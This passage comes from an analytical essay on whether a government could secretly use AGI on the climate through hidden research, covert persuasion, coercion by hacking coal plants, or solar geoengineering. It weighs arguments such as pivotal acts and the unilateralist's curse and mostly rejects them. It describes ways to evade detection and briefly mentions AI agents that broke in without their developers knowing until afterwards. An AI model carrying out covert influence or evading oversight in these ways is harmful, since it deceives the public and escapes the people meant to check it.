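Other estimates are similar. Microsoft and the consultancy PwC put the possible saving at 1 to 2.5 billion tonnes by 2030, and Google and the Boston Consulting Group at 2.6 to 5.3 billion. Stern and colleagues point out that companies selling AI produced both studies, and that neither was peer-reviewed or fully disclosed its methods. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could save about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035. All these figures are for fairly ordinary software, so we cannot infer from them what an AGI would do.

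AI also causes emissions through the electricity it uses. The agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. At the average carbon intensity of the world's power supply, generating that much electricity emits roughly 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Hattiangadi and colleagues' figure of 3% of global consumption by 2030 makes sense as a share of electricity, which is only about a fifth of the energy people use. If fossil fuels met most of the growth, data centres' emissions might reach half a billion tonnes, still under 1% of the world total.

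That is well below even the lowest estimate of savings, but the comparison is too favourable to AI, because data centres emit carbon whatever people use them for, while the savings depend on power companies, food manufacturers and drivers all changing what they do. Hattiangadi and colleagues make a stronger case about their deadline than about the danger from data centres. The 18% cut they call for would be about 10 billion tonnes a year, nearly twice Stern and colleagues' highest estimate, and the world would need it five years sooner.

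### Discovery: secret research, public factories

A government with an unreleased AGI could keep its research secret. Altman said in Abu Dhabi that 10,000 AI agents had worked for about four days to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. The National could not immediately verify this. If he is right, a company could complete a very large research effort inside its own data centres within a week. A search for a better battery would also need a chemistry laboratory, but governments have plenty of experience restricting access to laboratories.

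The secret battery would not help the climate until factories produced it in large numbers, and the factories, their suppliers and the battery itself would all be visible. But a ministry could give the recipe to a friendly company and let the company's chemists take the credit. Competitors would soon take the battery apart and learn how it worked, but they would find no evidence inside that an AI had designed it. A secret discovery could therefore slowly reduce warming, though only the discovery's origin would stay hidden.

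### Persuasion: hidden senders, visible laws

Nordgren lists "steering human behaviour" among the proposed uses of AI against climate change, which includes helping governments make nudges and regulations more effective. Stern and colleagues say that changes in lifestyle and consumer behaviour could reduce emissions by 40% to 70% by 2050, but persuasion would achieve far less than that without new infrastructure, such as train services for people to switch to. Another of their examples gives a better idea of what persuasion alone could do. If British households turned their thermostats down by one degree, they would save 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is less than 0.01% of world emissions.

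Influencing votes could do more. In June 2021, Swiss voters rejected a law to cut carbon dioxide emissions, with 51.6% against and 48.4% in favor. It would have passed if about two in every hundred voters had switched sides.

In experiments, a conversation with a chatbot can change people's stated opinions, in some cases for weeks. But the participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to pay attention. A covert campaign would have to reach people who could scroll past, while its opponents used AI too. Even if it changed someone's opinion about a carbon tax, for that to lower emissions the person would have to vote accordingly, a legislature would have to pass the tax, and the tax would have to survive the next election. A questionnaire at the end of a conversation cannot show whether any of that will happen, or whether the person will drive less a year later.

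Secrecy would be easier to achieve. Social media companies often catch covert campaigns because many accounts repeat the same phrases or post at the same times. A capable AI could write something different for every reader, though it would still need accounts to send the messages from. Opinion polls would not reveal the campaign either, because public opinion on climate policy moves for many reasons, including the weather. The resulting law would be public, but its supporters would believe they had made up their own minds.

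### Coercion: the victim knows

If a government broke into the controls of foreign coal plants, the owners would notice any shutdown at once, but finding the cause could take longer. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site for some time before security researchers identified it in 2010. A few failures can look like bad luck or bad maintenance, but they would not help the climate much.

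A large one-gigawatt coal plant emits about 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Cutting emissions by a billion tonnes a year, less than 2% of the world total, would therefore mean keeping about 170 such plants shut. The real number would be higher, because other coal and gas plants would generate more power to fill the gap. Nobody could mistake an outage of that size for a coincidence, and its victims would start looking for the attacker before their power came back.

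A threat is easier to hide than an attack. The government would have to tell the target country what it wanted, but that country might keep quiet to avoid humiliation. The public would then see only coal plants closing early for unconvincing reasons. This could last for a while with one or two countries, but each additional country would add more officials who knew about the threat and had a strong motive to repair their software and tell their allies.

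### Solar geoengineering: counting the flights

Solar geoengineering avoids most of the obstacles that slow mitigation. One country could do it with a single fleet of aircraft, without replacing any power stations or persuading anyone, and the cooling would begin within about a year. Of the four uses, it comes closest to how people imagine a government secretly fixing the climate.

Published engineering estimates make it possible to work out what such a programme would look like. No existing aircraft can carry a heavy load to 20 kilometres and stay there, so the estimates assume a new kind of tanker, about as heavy as a medium-sized airliner but with much larger wings. It would carry 25 tonnes of molten sulphur and burn it on board to make sulphur dioxide, which turns into reflective particles. Each million tonnes of sulphur a year would reduce the energy reaching the Earth by about 0.25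 watts per square metre, and each watt would lower the average temperature by about 0.8 °C. For *M* million tonnes of sulphur a year,

cooling ≈ 0.8 × 0.25 × *M* = 0.2*M* °C

flights per year ≈ 40,000 × *M*.

A programme that grew by 100,000 tonnes each year would develop like this:

| Year of programme | Sulphur per year | Aircraft | Flights per year | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 million tonnes | 8 | 4,007 | 0.02 °C |
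| 5 | 0.5 million tonnes | 34 | 20,036 | 0.10 °C |
| 10 | 1.0 million tonnes | 65 | 40,073 | 0.20 °C |
| 15 | 1.5 million tonnes | 95 | 60,109 | 0.30 °C |

By the fifteenth year, an aircraft would take off from each of four bases every 35 minutes, day and night. Matching the half-degree of cooling that followed the Pinatubo eruption would take about 100,000 flights a year, and probably more, because sulphur becomes less effective in larger amounts. *Investigating the ability of satellite occultation instruments to monitor possible geoengineering experiments* (Lange, Niemeier and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which 1 million tonnes a year reduced incoming energy by about 0.3 watts per square metre, but 10 million tonnes reduced it by only about 2.

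The aircraft alone would be very hard to hide. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) wrote *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs* to calm the fear that one state could secretly alter another's climate. They explain that civilians in an uninvolved country could spot the fleet, or use satellite instruments that already monitor sulphur from individual sources to look for fresh plumes of sulphur dioxide. They conclude that either method would reveal a programme long before it affected the climate in other countries. They accept that small experiments with no noticeable effect at the surface could easily stay hidden, and the even smaller test at Alameda shows how little outsiders may hear in advance.

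Satellites are worse at detecting the particles themselves, at least early on. Lange and colleagues simulated what an instrument like SAGE III, on the International Space Station, would detect. It measures how much sunlight the air blocks at about 15 sunrises and 15 sunsets a day. After a few years of steady injection at 1 or 2 million tonnes of sulphur a year, the particles stood out clearly from natural variation, but in the first month they did not. In the programme above, a government would not reach 1 million tonnes until its tenth year, when it would already be cooling the planet by 0.2 °C. Smaller amounts may also be detectable, but Lange and colleagues did not test them. So for the early years, the argument that the work could not stay secret depends mainly on detecting the aircraft and the sulphur dioxide plumes.

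American satellites can detect large quantities of particles but miss smaller quantities, so the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration is building a network of balloons that carry instruments into the stratosphere, according to its *2024 News & Events* (2024). One purpose is to find out whether another country is tampering with the climate. Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), in *The enhanced capabilities of mid-infrared limb emission sounding to observe stratospheric aerosol*, simulated observations from a proposed satellite mission called CAIRT and found that it would detect even very weak injections of sulphur dioxide within hours to a few days.

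CAIRT is only a proposal, though, and some existing instruments are nearing the end of their service lives. Reflective's *Securing continuity in climate monitoring* warns that several important monitoring systems will stop working before their replacements are ready. ESA's *STATISTICS Final Report V5* notes that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers have recommended investing in monitoring. A government willing to wait could time its first flights for a gap in the satellite record, but it would still have to hide its fleet of aircraft.

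Detecting a programme is also easier than finding out who runs it. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) describes a hypothetical coalition of countries that openly inject particles with a chemical or isotopic signature, so that air samples would reveal anyone else's particles. The samples would show where and in which seasons a full-scale rival was injecting. For a small covert programme, they would only narrow down the suspects, leaving intelligence agencies and diplomats to identify the culprit. No such coalition exists yet. Even without one, a government would find it hard to keep blaming a volcano, because an eruption ends and the programme would have to add sulphur continually.

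### What people on the ground would notice

Strange summers are very weak evidence of a secret programme. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a statistical classifier on simulated temperature, rainfall and sea ice to identify which of five injection plans had produced them. All five plans had the same target for average global temperature. The classifier could reliably tell them apart only 8 to 14 years after injections began. At best it was right 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and this required data from all over the world because no single region's temperature was enough.

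Other questions are easier to answer from the climate record. Petchetti and Visioni cite earlier work in which classifiers detected that a programme was running within about a decade, and identified which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated actor had used within about two years. A satellite can detect a plume of sulphur dioxide sooner than either. All of these methods rely on climate models and worldwide data that people don't have at home.

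The colour of the sky is not much better as evidence. Particles in the stratosphere can make it whiter, but Lemon, Keith and Albers (2025), in *Under a not so white sky*, found that whether people would notice depends strongly on how hazy the lower air is and how much material the programme uses. In a polluted city the change could be hard to see. The white trails behind airliners are not evidence of a programme, since they form from water vapour several kilometres below the height most plans call for.

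### Could AGI make the programme harder to see?

An AGI might design a particle that reflects much more sunlight for its weight. If it were ten times as effective as sulphur, half a degree of cooling would take about 10,000 flights a year, or 27 a day. If the particle contained no sulphur, there would be no sulphur dioxide plume, and one of Smith and colleagues' two methods would fail. This is a weakness in the case against secrecy, which rests mostly on studies of sulphur.

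It is not a large one, however. Any particle that cools the planet scatters sunlight, and many instruments measure scattered sunlight. The government would also need factories to make the new particle and a fleet of unusual aircraft to spread it. Hacking the instruments would mean falsifying data from several countries' satellites, and from balloons and ground stations, so that it all agreed. An AGI would be more useful for hiding its own part in the programme. Observers who found the aircraft would learn that somebody was cooling the planet, but they could not tell whether an AGI or people had planned the flights.

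A secret programme that is already cooling the planet noticeably is therefore very unlikely. Hidden research or persuasion is physically plausible and could stay secret for years, but it could reduce warming only slowly, through factories and laws that everyone could see. A government that wanted quick cooling would have to fly the aircraft and could expect other countries to find them.

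## What is the case for one government acting alone?

The case for a government using AGI on the climate alone and in secret has to be assembled from separate debates. Political theorists have asked whether a climate emergency could excuse authoritarian rule, and people who work on AI have asked whether the first group to build AGI should use it to settle humanity's future. Few of them discuss climate and AGI together. *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk* (Wiener and Rowell, 2025) covers both, but judging by its subtitle, it applies lessons from climate policy to AGI rather than considering how AGI could be used on the climate. The writers below each support one or two premises of the case, and several would reject its conclusion.

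### 1. Emergency: safety before procedure

The argument has three premises:

- A government that cannot keep its people safe has no right to rule, however democratic it is.
- When ordinary procedure stops a government from keeping people safe, safety takes priority.
- Climate change threatens safety on that scale, and ordinary procedure is too slow to deal with it.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) defends the first two in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*. He also thinks climate change is, or soon will be, a grave enough threat, but he leaves open whether only authoritarian methods could meet it.

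Mittiga divides legitimacy, the right to decide for others, into two levels. Foundational legitimacy requires a government to meet its citizens' essential safety needs, now and in the future. Contingent legitimacy requires it to use power in ways its subjects could accept, and ideas of what is acceptable have changed a great deal. In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer argued that rulers held power by descent from Adam, but most people in rich democracies now expect elections and individual rights. A government can usually satisfy both levels. When it cannot, Mittiga puts safety first, because people must survive before they can live well. He points out that democracies already do this. Abraham Lincoln suspended basic legal rights during the American Civil War, and many governments delayed elections and banned meetings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

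His examples of what a climate emergency might justify include restrictions on eating meat, censorship of climate denial, and a body with the power to overturn referendums against carbon taxes, such as the Swiss vote of 2021. But he offers these as a warning about what may happen if governments delay, and he says emergency measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the crisis requires. In a footnote he adds that transparency and accountability might also be defensible requirements.

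In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) reply to Mittiga that democracies handle climate change better than authoritarian governments do. They also argue that climate change is not an emergency, because an emergency must be sudden and temporary as well as urgent and dangerous, and with climate change "There is time to make laws." Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, quotes that line and responds with a hypothetical. Suppose scientists found an asteroid that was very likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century, and deflecting it would take decades. Most people would call that an emergency, even though it was neither sudden nor brief. The example supports a broader definition of "emergency" more than it supports emergency powers, because a parliament could vote many times in those decades, and the work would have to survive several changes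 of government.

The case for acting alone also depends on how little time is left. Mittiga, citing the UN's climate panel, says that global emissions must fall by 80% by 2030 for an even chance of holding warming to 1.5 degrees. The panel's 2018 report gave a smaller figure, a cut in carbon dioxide of about 45% from 2010 levels. Even that is far beyond what governments are doing, but Mittiga's figure makes ordinary lawmaking look more hopeless.

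It is also unclear whether democratic procedure is the main obstacle. Wallace (2025), in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?*, accepts that China builds power lines more forcefully than the United States, but says that putting thousands of coal miners out of work is not much easier in China than in India or America. Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, think that fossil fuel interests can capture both democracies and autocracies. Mittiga himself says there is no good evidence that either does better, and that corruption and economic development seem to matter more.

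*Climate Change as Political Catastrophe* (Brinkmann, 2025), a review of Mittiga's later book, raises two problems that matter more for a government acting alone. First, people can reasonably disagree about how much danger to put up with, so a government cannot decide what is safe before considering what is acceptable. Second, Brinkmann finds it unclear what the theory implies about how states should treat each other. In Mittiga's emergency, a government suspends its own citizens' rights in order to protect them. Mittiga offers no argument that it may also override the rights of foreigners, who never gave it the job of protecting them.

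### 2. Failed cooperation: waiting has victims

People will die while governments negotiate. Mittiga cites Nicholas Stern's estimate that warming of 2 to 3 degrees by 2100 would kill an extra 165,000 to 250,000 children a year in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. If one government could prevent many of those deaths without doing unacceptable harm to others, and had no good reason to expect an agreement in time, it would be choosing to let them happen by waiting.

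Countries have a poor record of cooperating on climate change. They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and Mittiga notes that annual emissions have since grown by more than 50%. He finds that virtually every regime, democratic or authoritarian, has fallen far short. But he doesn't conclude that one state should act for everyone. He wants mass protest and citizens' assemblies, which would involve more people in the decision. Ideally, he would have the assemblies' members chosen by lot and give them legal power to decide.

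The deaths show that a government must justify waiting, but acting can also have victims. The government must therefore also justify exposing other people to a new risk, and the argument relies on the unsupported assumption that this risk is acceptable. A government would also struggle to know when cooperation had failed, because climate talks have never collapsed for good and have instead produced weak agreements followed by slightly stronger ones. A government that waits until failure is certain may act too late, but acting sooner could wreck talks that would have succeeded.

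A government acting alone could also avoid most of this difficulty by cutting its own emissions. China, the United States and India together produce 42.6% of the world's emissions, according to Mittiga, and any of them could make cuts without a treaty and without imposing a new danger on anyone abroad. The failure of cooperation is a very good reason to do this, but a much weaker reason to break into another country's power stations or change the sunlight over its farms.

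### 3. Competence: the machine would govern better

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, considers giving AI the authority to make policy. A technocracy is rule by technical experts, and his version replaces the human experts with AI. He gives three premises:

- People should judge policies by the fundamental values of their society, and finding those values is the first purpose of politics.
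- A society should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
- AI is better than people at finding and enacting the best policies in certain areas of science, engineering and complex social and economic problems.

Sætra avoids arguing about technology by imagining a society that finds a "magical decision box" of unknown origin, which accepts goals and constraints and returns policies. Rigorous tests show that it does much better than human experts, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use it.

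He considers five objections: that people need to take part in politics, that a government is not legitimate without their participation, that machines cannot make moral decisions, that nobody can see how machines reach their decisions, and that nobody is accountable for the results. He mainly answers the first two by saying that politics would continue but would be about values, which more people can understand than tax schedules. In response to the moral objection, he points out that AI already affects people's welfare when it helps decide who gets bail or a loan, and he thinks the real issue is who is accountable for those effects. He also says that politicians don't understand all of their economists' reasoning either, and can judge both economists and AI by their results.

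Climate policy looks like a good candidate for such a system because it involves huge quantities of data and its consequences last for centuries. But Sætra's evidence that AI can make policy is thin. One example is an "AI economist" that designed taxes to raise productivity and reduce inequality, but only in a simulation. He did not think the AI of 2020 could run a technocracy, and he says readers can consider the paper "null and void" until his third premise comes true. The defence is "shallow" partly because he sets aside bias, privacy and the loss of freedom.

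His own conditions are the best reply to using his argument here. He requires that people keep control of society's goals through a democratic process, that humans supervise the AI, and that they can take over if it fails. He also answers the complaint about opacity by saying that a decision is transparent if "nothing is hidden or secret". A secret deployment would fail that test, and the public could not set goals for a system it did not know about.

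The size of the problem creates two further difficulties. Sætra writes about the values of "the society in question", but many societies share the climate, and they may not agree on how warm the world should be. The society with the box also tested it thoroughly before trusting it, whereas there is no second planet on which to test a way of managing the whole climate. Sætra also notes that COVID-19 disrupted many machine-learning models that had been trained on normal behaviour. If that is typical, people should be slowest to hand over control in an emergency, which makes this argument hard to combine with the first.

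Sætra later wrote about the other side of the question. According to the University of Oslo's summary, he thinks that if human involvement in politics matters, its supporters may need new and stronger defences of it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, one of his co-authors, has called the prospect of an AI ruling for the sake of the environment a "Green Leviathan".

### 4. Pre-emption: someone worse may go first

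If a government holds back, a more reckless or oppressive one may deploy AGI before it. The argument for going first has three premises: the worse deployment is likely, going first would make it less likely, and going first would do less harm than it prevents. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *q* if the government holds back and *q*′ if it goes first. Let *H* be the harm the rival would do and *D* the harm of the government's own deployment. Going first is better only if

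*D* < (*q* − *q*′) × *H*.

People who make this argument tend to talk about *H*, because it is easy to imagine a dictator with an AGI. But if going first only makes the rival hurry, *q*′ may be as high as *q*, and then no value of *H* is large enough to justify acting alone.

The boldest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is now known for its warnings about advanced AI. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes his definition of a "pivotal act" as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". His usual example is an AI that melts the world's specialised AI chips so that nobody can build a dangerous system, though he has said he would not actually do this. He defined the term narrowly because he expected people to stretch it to cover any useful project. Cooling the planet by half a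 degree would not qualify unless it permanently improved humanity's prospects.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, replied in 2022 with *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He describes people who believe that the best or only way to reduce the risk of human extinction is for one team with a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force, though not necessarily with violence. He thinks their arguments are flawed and that holding the belief harms an institution. Rivals who learned that a laboratory or government intended to shut them down would have a reason to work faster and share less about safety, even if it never built anything.

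One defender, commenting on the post about Yudkowsky's definition, complains that such objections are too general. The commenter argues that AGI would be new, so the lack of past pivotal acts proves little. That is reasonable, but it also means that anyone attempting a pivotal act would have no experience to check the plan against. Yudkowsky has since called for an international ban on building superintelligence.

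Dario Amodei made a more conventional proposal in a 2024 essay, which he called an "entente". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply of chips and delaying its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. The proposal was not secret, it would involve several governments, and the passage describing it is about defending democracy, so it provides little of the argument needed for a climate programme run by one state.

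In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark (2024) replied that countries competing to build AGI are in a "suicide race". One side can come out ahead in an ordinary arms race, but Tegmark expects both sides to lose if either builds an AGI, because he thinks people will learn to build one before they learn to control it. He also says that a Western push would make a Chinese one almost certain and that each side would neglect safety. In the terms above, *D* would be enormous and *q*′ would be no lower than *q*.

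A commenter on Tegmark's essay pointed out that the two sides' underlying disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Nobody can measure either risk well. Tegmark's fear of losing control looks somewhat better founded now that AI developers have admitted they learned of break-ins by their own agents only afterwards, although those agents were a long way from taking over the world.

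Tegmark is also one of the few writers here to mention the climate. He recommends "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals, and thinks it could help stabilise the climate by speeding up research on generating, distributing and storing energy. He would let companies deploy AGI only after they had shown it was safe, with numerical limits on risk like those for nuclear reactors. If he is right about tool AI, a government does not need to be the first to build AGI to get better energy technology.

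### 5. Secrecy: disclosure could be dangerous

A government with an AGI would have real reasons to keep it secret. If it announced the AGI, other states would know what to steal and where to attack, and might race to build their own. The announcement could also frighten the public, or give opponents time to stop a programme that would have saved lives. These dangers justify secrecy only if secrecy reduces them and no less secretive approach would be enough.

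Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examines a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into one project under its control, without taking a position on whether it should. One danger she describes is theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which would let the thief run a copy. She cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to protect weights from a determined state without government help. She also thinks hostile states might threaten military action or attempt sabotage as the project nears completion.

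All of this supports hiding technical details. A government can keep the weights and the location of the computers secret and still tell the public that the system exists and what it is for. Many countries with nuclear weapons acknowledge having them but keep the designs secret. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give a board of technical experts the legal power to block major decisions, and she wants protection for staff who report dangers, so her proposal wouldn't hide the project from everyone outside it.

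Secrecy may also make a race worse. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because they could not see what it had. The United States expanded its own missile forces, and satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few. A state that suspects a hidden AGI may likewise prepare for a greater threat than the one that exists.

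The worry about panic is the weakest of these arguments. Disaster researchers have generally found that mass panic is rare, and officials may be tempted to call ordinary opposition panic. The organisers of the Alameda test kept it secret so that critics would not stop it, but the secrecy gave the city a reason to stop it. If a government expects people to object to a programme, that is a reason to tell them about it.

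### 6. Later endorsement: they will thank us

On this view, a government may act first and let the public judge the outcome. People often forgive a broken rule after a success. The argument assumes that later approval can justify a decision made without asking the public, that the public would approve, and that officials can reliably predict this.

None of these sources defends acting first and asking the public afterwards. The closest is Sætra's suggestion that people could judge an AI by whether it brings them closer to their goals. Sætra cites the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that government by the people would often fail to produce results that satisfied them. But the public Sætra describes chooses the goals beforehand and knows that the AI is in charge.

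The government must act before the approval exists. Officials can only forecast it, and they are making that forecast about their own plan. A government that was wrong would have used the same reasoning. Those who had died could not be asked, and people who had lost a harvest might not approve even if the average person was better off.

Secrecy further weakens the case for relying on people's later approval, because they cannot endorse a programme they never hear about. The government would have to tell them at some point. They would also need to know what would have happened without the programme, which is hard to establish with the climate. The sulphur programme described earlier would achieve 0.2 °C of cooling in ten years, which nobody could feel. Their approval would be worth even less if the government had used its AGI to persuade them, because the government would have helped to produce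 it.

### What each argument supports

| Argument | Acting fast | Acting alone | Acting secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Yes | Not over people abroad | No |
| Failed cooperation | Yes | Yes, most clearly on a country's own emissions | No |
| Competence | Not by itself | No | No |
| Pre-emption | Yes | Yes, though a coalition could do it | At most until deployment |
| Secrecy | No | No | Yes, for technical details |
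| Later endorsement | No | Yes, if officials can predict approval | Only until the public can judge |

The emergency argument supports only acting fast, since many governments can act fast together. Failed cooperation and pre-emption are the main arguments for acting alone, and neither requires keeping the public uninformed for long. The dangers of disclosure are the main reason for secrecy, but they are not a reason to deploy anything. Even with all six arguments combined, a government would still need to show that the same action was urgent, that no partner would join it, and that telling people would ruin it.

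### Would it justify any of the four uses?

Using AGI to discover new technology comes closest to justifying a government acting alone. A government needs nobody's permission to look for a cheaper battery, and it may reasonably guard the AGI during the research, provided it can control the system. Keeping the results secret is harder to defend, because clean steel helps the climate most when every steelmaker knows how to make it, and the people who test a new material for safety may need to know how it was designed. Tegmark's point about tool AI also applies, because a government should not take the extra risk of using an AGI if a more limited system would find the same battery.

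It would be hard to call covert persuasion necessary while the government could still argue openly for a carbon tax, even though Mittiga is prepared to consider censorship in an emergency. Covert persuasion would also interfere with the public's judgement, which Sætra relies on to set the goals and which any later endorsement would have to express.

The case for coercing other countries fails more clearly. Closing enough foreign coal plants to affect the climate would cut power to hospitals and water pumps. And if a government's first duty is to keep its own people safe, as the emergency argument holds, then the government under attack has a duty to resist, and possibly to retaliate.

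Solar geoengineering is the most difficult case, because it could reduce dangerous heat fairly quickly and one country could afford it. If a heatwave had killed millions of people, other governments had refused to help, and careful research suggested that a small amount of cooling would save many more people than it killed, a government might have a serious argument for starting alone. It would not have much of an argument for secrecy, because designing and building the aircraft would take years, leaving time to announce the plan and hear objections, and other countries would probably find the fleet anyway. It would not need an AGI either, since people could plan the flights. Even if it started openly, it would be choosing a temperature for everyone else, and any country that wanted more cooling could send up its own aircraft.

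## How does acting alone go wrong, even with good intentions?

A well-meaning government that acts alone can misjudge whether its plan will do good, and its AI can pursue the goal by means that officials never wanted. The first mistake can happen without AI, and the second could happen even if many countries acted together. Secrecy makes both more likely because it excludes people who might have noticed the problem.

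### The most optimistic actor decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree. All twenty want what is best for the world and estimated honestly, but the most optimistic estimate alone determines whether the planet is cooled. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

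The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" includes the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

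In the mathematical version, each of *N* actors estimates the value of an act, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. An actor goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero. If the act is harmful and each actor has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking it good, then

P(someone acts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about as large as a typical error. An actor will go ahead only if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 58% with five actors, 82% with ten and 97% with twenty. Each actor's estimate still averages −1 however large the group is, but the highest of five estimates averages slightly above zero.

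Other ways of deciding give very different results, even with the same five actors and the same errors:

| Rule for five actors | Harmful act (−1) goes ahead | Helpful act (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 58% | over 99% |
| One actor, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Average the estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Everyone must agree | under 1% | 42% |

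Requiring unanimity prevents nearly all of the harm, but it blocks the helpful act 58% of the time, because one pessimist is enough to stop it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. UN climate conferences also decide by consensus, so a government may well be right that good proposals fail there, but the table doesn't support acting alone instead. If helpful and harmful acts are equally common, letting anyone act does no better on average than requiring unanimity, and both do worse than letting one randomly chosen actor decide for everyone.

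### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors who care about the common good reduce their willingness to act or veto alone by just enough to cancel the curse. The most obvious way is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. They accept that this can be slow, that some information is dangerous to share, and that people who have seen the same evidence may still disagree.

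Actors can also correct their estimates without speaking to each other. An actor whose decision would make the difference should assume that its estimate is the highest in the group, and therefore probably too high. In one version of the model, the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a lone actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. With four actors and a true value of −1, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of the harmful act from about 50% to 9%, while a helpful act worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. The rule works this well only if all four actors follow it and know roughly how many others there are. If one of them keeps its threshold at zero, the chance of the harmful act rises from 9% to 21%.

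Their last approach is to obey a shared rule while continuing to disagree, which they summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". The rule might be an existing law, a majority vote, or an imagined vote in which each actor asks whether most of the others would approve. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975.

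Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act has a hidden bias. Countries that thought an intervention was a bad idea may never have developed the means to carry it out, so they would have no vote. Similarly, a government that has taken over an AGI in order to use it is unlikely to have average views about using it.

### Does the curse apply here?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their argument. Mavericks have often been right, and if Daniel Ellsberg had followed a rule of deferring to his peers, he would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American study of the Vietnam War. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other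 reasons, so the curse happened to push them in the right direction. Ellsberg is also an odd precedent for a secret programme, since he acted alone so that more people could judge the war.

Another of their cases is closer to the argument for pre-emption. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might make a bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. After war broke out he thought the Germans were probably working on one, so he told colleagues, which helped to start Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. His intentions were good throughout, but he had acted on an estimate of a rival's work that he could not check.

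If only one government had an AGI, the 58% in the example would fall to 16%. That is still more than ten times the error rate from averaging five estimates. The other four estimates could come from excellent climate scientists elsewhere, even in countries with no AGI or aircraft. A government with the only AGI avoids the curse, but it can still make ordinary mistakes that other people could help it find.

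In the model, the actors' errors are also independent, but governments read the same journals and use similar climate models, so they may all be wrong in the same direction. If the correlation between any two actors' errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five does the harmful act falls from 58% to about 41%. But the chance that their average estimate is wrong rises from 1% to about 10%, because pooling cancels only errors that aren't shared. With perfect correlation, both figures are 16%. Correlated errors therefore weaken both the curse and the remedy. AI could make the problem worse, because five governments might all get the same mistaken advice from copies of one AI model.

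Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions often deal with the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Similarly, he thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start cooling the planet over the world's objections, because countries would negotiate first and share their estimates in the process. He considers the curse most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. A secret deployment would also bypass the kind of negotiations and trials that he relies on in the cooling and drug examples.

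Other actors can sometimes undo a harmful act, which makes the curse milder. But Bostrom and colleagues note that undoing it costs money, that the harm may occur before anyone notices, and that actors who disagree may keep working against each other. For example, a country that objected to solar geoengineering might try to warm the planet again by releasing a powerful greenhouse gas. The two interventions would not fully cancel out, because sunlight and greenhouse gases affect rainfall differently.

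### The free-driver problem

Better information would remove disagreements about facts, but countries may also want different temperatures. A cold country may be content with a little warming, while a country whose crops are failing may want a lot of cooling. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) describes what happens when any one of these countries can afford to cool the whole planet.

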